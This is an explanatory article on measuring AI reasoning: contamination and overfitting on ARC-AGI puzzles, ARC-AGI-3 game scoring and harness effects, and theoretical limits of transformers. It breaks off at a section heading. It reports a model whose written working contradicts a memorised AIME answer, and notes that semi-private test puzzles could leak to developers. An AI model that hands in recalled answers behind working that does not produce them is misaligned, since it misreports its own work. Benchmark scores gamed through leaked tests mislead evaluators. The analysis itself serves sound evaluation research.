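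CompressARC can't have recalled a solution, because its weights were random until it started on each puzzle. It shows that a system can work out some of these rules from two or three examples alone. Its 4% score amounts to only about five puzzles, but random guessing would solve none. In Chollet's terms, the system has no experience but does have priors, because its network is designed to treat rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which helps with these puzzles.

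AlexNot has more built-in knowledge of this kind. Its score comes from puzzles its developers could see while choosing the detectors, so it may do less well on hidden ones. The Tiny Recursive Model can't have benefited from internet text, but it may have benefited from training on similar puzzles. Likewise, the 76-million-parameter model was trained from scratch, so it inherited no knowledge from a language model, but practice on many synthetic puzzles may have helped it.

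Scores in the table mostly rise with the amount of training material, as they would if the systems relied heavily on resemblance to earlier puzzles. But the systems with more material are also far larger and use more computing power, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences raises the scores. We can't tell from Chen's result either, because although leaked answers are very unlikely on the private set, any model in the system may have trained on many similar puzzles.

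Nguyen and Trinh tested the effect of extra puzzles by training NVARC's released model further. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. When they added 95,993 synthetic puzzles generated from 12,000 distinct rules, the model scored 28.61%, no better than before the extra training. The synthetic puzzles looked quite different from the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of their example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The small set of real puzzles, which closely resembled the test, improved the score more than the combined set, which was about fifty times larger. The model had already trained on millions of samples, so another batch may have had little effect.

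## Training on material that resembles a hidden test

A developer can prepare a model for a secret test without seeing it if similar material is public. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they call it knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples in too much detail and then does badly on new ones, so a hidden test exposes the problem. With knowledge-dependent overfitting, the model also does well on the hidden test, because the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones. In the earlier formula, recall (*m*) is zero and the chance of solving a new question (*p*) is high, but perhaps only for questions of this type.

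### How developers come to train on similar material

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, according to a correction in the model's *System Card* (2025). The first version had mentioned only the training puzzles. Anthropic's reported scores come from the semi-private puzzles, which it did not train on.

Developers can also generate puzzles in bulk, as NVARC did. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built for research. It combines a layout (such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it), a selector (the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (turn them green). Changing the selector to "objects above the rectangle" gives a new rule. Twenty options for each part would give up to 8,000 combinations, each of which can produce any number of example grids.

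Puzzles like these suit reinforcement learning because a program can check every answer. A model trained this way may learn general habits, such as checking for symmetry early, as well as particular rules.

Some training on similar material is accidental. Anthropic filters out documents that share too many 20-token sequences with a test, but rephrased AIME problems and their solutions still ended up in Opus 4.5's training data. One problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written in lowest terms. The model's working gave 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, yet it wrote 237, the correct answer. It had subtracted the empty set twice, and the true probability is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128, which gives 109 + 128 = 237. Anthropic takes the mismatch between the working and the answer as a sign of memorisation.

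### The colour names in Gemini's reasoning

ARC Prize's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think presented the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." This matches ARC's colour scheme, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

This is unlikely to be luck, because assigning the ten colours to digits at random would get both of these right one time in 90. The colours also don't match the standard numbering of text colours in a computer terminal, which would have given yellow and cyan. The puzzle files contain only digits, so the model probably learned the names from other ARC material, such as the code of a puzzle viewer or a discussion of solutions. Its training data therefore included material about ARC, and it recognised the format from the grids alone.

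Knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't solve an ARC puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of training helps models on their tests, but they can't say by how many points. They also can't tell whether it was deliberate, and an ordinary web crawl would pick up plenty of ARC material.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

One way to estimate the effect is to change how the grids are written. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became !, 1 became ?, and so on. The digits are arbitrary labels, so each puzzle keeps the same rule. The team ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public test puzzles of each benchmark.

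| Benchmark | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% | 8 points |

The fall on ARC-AGI-1, which has 400 public test puzzles, is far too large to be chance. The fall on ARC-AGI-2 is about nine puzzles out of 120, so its size is uncertain. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted GPT-5.2 to the digits.

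Other explanations are possible. Ordinary code and data contain many grids of numbers but few of punctuation, so even a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might read the digits more easily. The puzzles were also public, so the model may have earned some of the lost points by recalling answers. A better test would use hidden puzzles and shuffle the digits, so that 3 means magenta and 6 means green. It would still not detect the effect in a model trained on recoloured puzzles, as NVARC's was.

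GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an unusual notation. Most of its ability, then, did not depend on the digits.

### What public and semi-private scores can reveal

In November 2025, The Decoder reported Poetiq's observation that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, probably because of contamination. On ARC-AGI-1, such a gap could also arise because the public puzzles are easier. The ARC-AGI-2 sets are matched in difficulty, so a large gap there would suggest that a model had memorised public answers.

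Practice on similar puzzles should help about equally with the public and hidden sets and leave no gap between the scores. ARC Prize verifies only scores on hidden puzzles, which excludes memorised public answers but does not protect against knowledge-dependent overfitting.

The semi-private set can also leak, because every test of a commercial model sends the puzzles through the company's interface. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had tested models from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies never receive the correct outputs, whereas OpenAI holds most of FrontierMath's solutions. But a company that kept the puzzles could pay people to solve them or use a model that already gets most of them right.

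ARC Prize has enforced its rule that companies must not keep the puzzles. It declined to run verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data from the model to be retained, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Comparing a model's scores on the semi-private and private puzzles could reveal a leak. But the private puzzles never leave the competition machines, so the comparison is possible only for open-weight models small enough to run on those machines.

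### Whether a model finds the intended rule

A model can also produce the right grid from a rule that only works because of the format. Beger and colleagues looked for this by asking models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids. They compared the models' rules with rules that people wrote in an earlier study. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

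In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the digits that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right grid only because of the numbers that happened to represent the colours.

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. Judged only on whether the grids were correct, o3 scored slightly higher than people, 76% to 73%.

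The comparison with people is not quite fair, because they saw coloured pictures and had no digits to misuse. The team also couldn't classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, though that is an extreme assumption. A model may also have reached its answer in a different way from the rule it stated, although the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

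The opposite mismatch appeared when the models were given pictures. When o3 could run code, it gave the intended rule for 40% of the grids but produced only 29% of the grids correctly. A score based on correct grids can therefore understate how often a model finds the intended rule, as well as overstate it.

### New puzzles about old concepts

If practice on public puzzles explains much of a high score, models should do worse on new puzzles about the same concepts. Mondorf and colleagues used their generator to make 1,600 new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones.

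The new puzzles may simply be harder. For example, an original puzzle about counting typically shows the count as separate bars, while the new ones draw stripes over the input grid. The generator can also express every original ConceptARC rule, so the team could make fresh grids for the old rules and see whether scores fall. A large fall would be much harder to attribute to difficulty.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) test whether models can use a puzzle's rule in five ways: writing a program for it, spotting pairs of grids that break it, making a new example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from an output to an input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but on only 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles. The team estimates that the new puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1, so difficulty may explain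 some of the drop.

Some of these failures also come from ordinary unreliability. On 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed every test, trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single use five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the model had only been asked to repeat the same use.

### Is practice a form of memorising?

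Learning a type of problem from thousands of examples is arguably still memorising, only of methods instead of answers. Another experiment by Mondorf and colleagues supports this. They trained a small network from scratch on the 1,600 new puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, and with 24 examples it got 77.4%. The best reasoning model in the study scored 63.5% from three examples.

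The network uses a separate learned label for each rule, so it can't attempt a new rule without retraining. Training did not make it better at working out rules from a few examples. In Chollet's terms, the developers raised its skill by giving it more experience.

The counterargument is that such training is ordinary learning. A student who prepares for a maths exam by working through ten years of past papers has learned mathematics, and few people would say the grade came from memorisation. People also come to ARC puzzles with years of experience looking at shapes and solving other puzzles.

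Some evidence suggests that language models learn more than a separate solution to each puzzle. Mondorf's team examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it read each puzzle's examples. Two puzzles that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model seems to represent operations that many rules share, though the team has not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

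A test of transfer would separate the two views. Suppose that practice raises two models' scores on hidden ARC puzzles from 40% to 90%, and that both then try to find rules in strings of letters, a format neither has practised. If only one model has improved at this new task, that model has become better at finding rules, while the other has become better only at ARC.

Spiesberger and colleagues made such comparisons in their near-copy experiments. The table shows how Olmo 3's scores changed after training on copies of half of a benchmark's questions, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5.

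| Training material | Change on the other half | Change on the related test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MuSR stories | +21 points | −1 (TrueDetective) |
| Near copies of MuSR stories | +20 | +1 (TrueDetective) |
| Exact copies of MBPP exercises | +2 | −6 (HumanEval) |
| Near copies of MBPP exercises | +7 | +12 (HumanEval) |

Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises raised scores on those exercises by 17 points but had little effect on scores for other programming questions, which is consistent with memorisation. Training on near copies raised both sets of scores, as we would expect from practice. The MuSR results are less informative, because Olmo 3 was close to chance on TrueDetective. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so the smaller changes could be luck.

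The method in the training material seems to matter more than the topic. Olmo 3's MuSR score barely changed after training on the passages closest in meaning to the test questions, excluding near copies.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of interactive games, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

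In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, but can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 5 improved on Witness overall, so at least some of its gain probably carried over. Judging how much would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

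## Unfamiliar games, and scores that depend on the surrounding software (ARC-AGI-3)

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 to test whether a model can work out how a game behaves and how to win it. A model can learn only by playing, and every move counts against it, whereas the solved examples in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle let it test a rule before answering. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, and by November ARC Prize listed one at 100%. Part of that rise came from a change in what the testing software let the models remember.

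### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player can restart a level at any time, but the restart counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

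In the public game cd82, one key turns a bucket and another makes it apply paint. The player has to try the keys to learn this (exploration), work out that the bucket's direction decides where the paint goes (modelling), realise that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top-left corner (inferring the goal), and choose the right order of key presses (planning). The public games have between six and ten levels. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

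ARC Prize publishes only 25 of the games and splits the rest equally between a semi-private and a private set. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, came with over a thousand public practice puzzles. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and anything close to an existing video game. As with ARC-AGI-2, they checked for pairs of games so alike that one short program could solve both.

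Scores on the public games are a poor measure of novel reasoning. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people made.

### How the score counts actions

For each level that a model completes,

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model needs 25, it earns (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. If it needs 40, it earns 25%. (The formula printed in the technical report squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's documentation both put the maximum at 115%.)

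Only actions that affect the game count, not reasoning or tool calls. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and an unfinished one scores zero.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with *n* levels,

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

where *S*₁ is the score on the first level, and so on. A model that completes the first four of six levels at 64% each gets 6.4/21, or about 30%. Even with perfect play on those four levels, it could not get more than 10/21, or 48%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

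A benchmark score of 30% can mean that a model plays about a third of the games well and fails at the rest, or that it finishes every level of every game but takes almost twice as many actions as a person.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation tested members of the public in San Francisco, usually ten or more per game. Each person played for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. None of them had seen the games before, and they had one attempt at each game. People and models received the same short instructions and the same list of actions.

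For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's result, but on at least one level a lucky early choice could make that result impossible for others to match. Switching to the median and raising the cap together increased scores by about half a point.

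Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so "human level" here means the performance of a typical successful player. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, as with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). From the logs of those attempts, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%, so a model that scores 100% is far ahead of the average person.

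### From under 1% to 63% on the Standard harness

ARC Prize's *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface, with no tools. The scores below were measured with that harness on the 55 semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
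| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The order of the earliest models means little, because it reversed after the scoring changed. In March, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. After the change, Opus 4.6 had 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. Opus 5's score may be slightly low for its date because, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it only at its high reasoning setting, not at the maximum.

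When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, as reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it changed its harness slightly, rewording the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. Opus 4.6 and the other models in the launch results had played with the older wording. The effect was probably small, because ARC Prize had already told models in the old prompt that their whole reply would be carried to the next turn, and Opus 4.8 reached only 1.5% with the new wording.

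### What went wrong in 160 early runs

In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games, along with the reasoning behind their moves. The team wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

Most often, the models identified what an action did but never turned this into a rule for the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never worked out that it should point the bucket before painting to copy the target, and scored zero.

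The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout, and wasted its actions testing ideas from that game. Recall lowered the score here, though it usually raises benchmark scores, because a superficial resemblance led the model to apply the wrong knowledge.

Finally, a model could win a level with a wrong idea of how it works. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never got past it. The first of the seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, so the model's game score of 2.04% implies a score of about 57% on that level, where it used only about a third more actions than the human baseline.

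Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a theory early and sticking to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5's reasoning more often contained the right idea but the model didn't act on it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5's reasoning identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is not perfectly even, because GPT-5.5's reasoning is normally hidden and ARC Prize had to use a separate test mode to get it.

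### What the software lets a model remember

In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI found that the Standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past actions and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and conclusions behind its moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

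The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids, and a game can easily take hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so it can build on its earlier plans. *Compaction* summarises the conversation when it grows too long, whereas the Standard harness cuts off the beginning. Both are general features of OpenAI's API, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex also use them.

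With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder semi-private games. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about three-fifths of its public one. If that ratio held with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

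Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize may already have tested models unequally by running OpenAI's through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

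When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both setups. The second, the *Provider Adapter*, compacts long conversations and keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The table shows Astra's score on the semi-private games and the cost of the whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
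|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves to finish. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize's human testers played about nine games per session, which works out at $14 per game before bonuses. People are therefore much cheaper than the model here, unlike on ARC-AGI-2.

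With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Its score can still be close to 100%, because a level finished in fewer actions than the baseline earns up to 115%, which makes up for a slower level in the same game.

Astra's reasoning also looked very different from that of the spring models. ARC Prize describes how Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed at this step of turning single observations into a model of the game.

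Other models have since scored at or near 100%. In November, ARC Prize's results page listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is the adapter score, so these results should not be compared with the 62.7%.

The same page shows that a model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and very badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on the puzzles, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 84%, but it scored 2.6% on the games, where Sonnet 5.5 scored 72%. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap.

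### Systems built for the games

Some teams have designed software specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's rule excludes such software from the official scores. In 2025 ARC Prize held a preview competition with three hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 12.58%, using a small image-processing network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. The runner-up, with 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had visited. Both systems searched for a winning sequence of actions by exploring as widely as they could, and neither needed a language model.

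A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a language model run Python code to search its own history, so it doesn't have to reread every grid. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the public game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones.

The example is less clear than that. The researchers developed their harnesses on three other games, so tr87 and bp35 were both new to them, yet the harness worked on tr87 and failed on bp35. Difficulty doesn't explain the zero on bp35 either. Few people finished that game, but at least 10 of the 14 who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels.

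*Schema* (2026) describes an agent that learns how an unknown environment works by inferring a program for it. The tests cover all 25 public games (183 levels) and no others, because ARC Prize doesn't release the rest for general academic use. Researchers can look at the public games while designing an agent, so a high score may partly reflect what the researchers learned from those games.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that NVIDIA's AVO harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but does not specify whether the levels came from public or hidden games. Clearing every level is also a weaker result than scoring 100%. A system that clears every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, which is less than Opus 5 scored without the harness.

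Changing how the games are presented can raise scores as much as changing what the model remembers. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. It had scored 0.4% on the official test. The grids may therefore have caused much of the difficulty. ARC Prize had concluded that they did not, because the model that scored 97.1% on tr87 could evidently read them. But the text versions may have been easier because they could not reproduce inherently spatial puzzles.

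### Did the adapter reveal a skill or supply it?

TNW argues that Astra's 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also criticises the widely reported comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With the adapter, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored around 30%, according to an OpenAI estimate quoted by intenex, a commenter on Hacker News. Astra scores far higher in either comparison, so the harness can't account for the whole rise.

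One reading of the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores on the two harnesses is that the Standard harness understated the model's ability. The adapter contains no rules, strategies or hints about the games, and the model's weights are the same in both setups. The human testers, whose results define a score of 100%, also kept their memory between moves. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a list of past moves and a few notes, would probably play badly too.

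The other view is that deciding what to remember is part of learning a game. On the Standard harness, the model has to pick out what matters and write it down. The adapter saves the reasoning automatically and summarises the history, and nobody outside the company can read what it saves. If a summary turns scattered observations into a clear account of the rules, the adapter has done some of the work that the benchmark is meant to test.

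With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. There should have been little private reasoning to save, so most of the advantage probably came from keeping a continuous record of the game. Keeping a record is much closer to ordinary memory than to problem-solving, which favours the view that the Standard harness understated the model's ability. Compaction could still have contributed, and a run that kept the full history without summaries would help to separate its effect from that of the continuous record.

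A model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to notice single effects but fail to combine them, which was the most common error in the 160 runs from the May analysis. Some apparent failures to form a theory may therefore have happened because the harness discarded the model's reasoning. This is a less convincing explanation for mistaking ls20 for Breakout, although a model that has to reinterpret the screen every turn also has more chances to get it wrong.

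## The case that language models have built-in limits on reasoning

A model scored higher on unfamiliar games when it could keep its reasoning between moves, with no change to its weights, so some apparent limits came from the test software. Several researchers argue that other limits lie in the models themselves. Their arguments concern how the network computes, why accuracy falls as puzzles grow, what training can add, and whether a model can reason beyond what it has read.

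### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The transformers behind language models have a fixed number of layers. To produce each token, the model runs the text through every layer once, in a *forward pass*. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. Only a fixed number of steps can therefore build on one another before the token appears, however long the question is.

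Shallow circuits have the same property. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, or a majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of them are. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. A family of circuits is shallow if the depth stays the same as the input grows, even if the number of gates increases. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can compute only what shallow circuits can. The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit that does the same calculation, then joins these circuits.

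A game with cups shows what this rules out. With two cups, where each instruction is either "swap them" or "leave them", only the number of swaps matters, and a shallow circuit can count them in parallel. With five cups and instructions that rearrange all of them, the order of the instructions matters too. Nobody knows how to find the final arrangement in a number of parallel rounds that stays fixed as the number of instructions grows.

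*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps can't solve these problems at every size, even with the best possible weights. More layers let it handle somewhat longer inputs, but it will still fail at some length. These results assume standard conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

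### How written steps lift the bound

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working. It runs all its layers again for each token, and each pass can use the tokens before it. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore do up to a million layers of computation in sequence. To solve the puzzle with five cups, it only has to write down the arrangement after each instruction, and each of those steps is easy.

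Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing.

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | Rough number if *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what shallow circuits can |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
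| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, looks back to the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote then.

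*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a problem equivalent to the five cups, with 60 possible rearrangements. Small transformers trained to write the running result after each instruction solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60.

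They then erased the written working of open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows that the models relied on what they had written, but not that the problems were impossible without it, because nobody knows how well the best single-pass system could do on those tests. Shuffling the sentences of the working did not lower accuracy, probably because the models could still read the answer.

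One objection is that the strongest theorems don't describe real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that the classic proof that transformers can imitate any computer needs unlimited precision, while real models store numbers with a fixed number of digits. But *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that even at fixed precision, *T* written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, although the proof lets the network's internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the text. Laptops also have limited memory, and few people take that as a limit on what software can work out.

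The positive theorems are also limited, because they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such results to trained models a central challenge.

### The cost of writing everything down

Writing out steps lets a model get past a limit on what it can compute, but it uses more tokens. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studied three tasks, including whether a list of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros and whether a route connects two points. In the paper's mathematical model of a transformer, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. GPT-5.2 behaved roughly this way, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it had too few tokens.

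The bound assumes that only a small, fixed amount of information can pass from one part of the text to another each time the model produces a token. This assumption is stricter than those behind the circuit results, under which a transformer can compare the numbers of ones and zeros in a single pass, because a majority gate makes that comparison. The bound therefore applies to a plausible simplification of current models, not to every possible transformer. A model that can run code also avoids most of the work, because a one-line program can count the ones.

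The theory therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a model can solve long sequential problems without writing out intermediate steps. According to the theory, a model that can write as much as it needs faces only the limits that apply to any computer, plus the compute needed to generate the tokens.

### Apple's controlled puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that real models don't use written steps well, even if such steps can in principle solve these problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. A program checked every move. Models had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

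The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 discs (31 moves), but models began to fail at about 8 discs (255 moves).

On all four puzzles, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest versions, but worse on medium-sized ones. Both kinds failed on the largest puzzles.

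Other findings suggested that a shortage of computing did not fully explain the result. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. They still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution method. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs (before move 50) than with 10 (after more than 100 correct moves). Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

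The Apple team chose the puzzles to avoid contamination, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions. The team suspected that familiarity affected the results. Claude failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. The team suggested that larger versions might be rare on the web.

### Impossible crossings and answers that were too long

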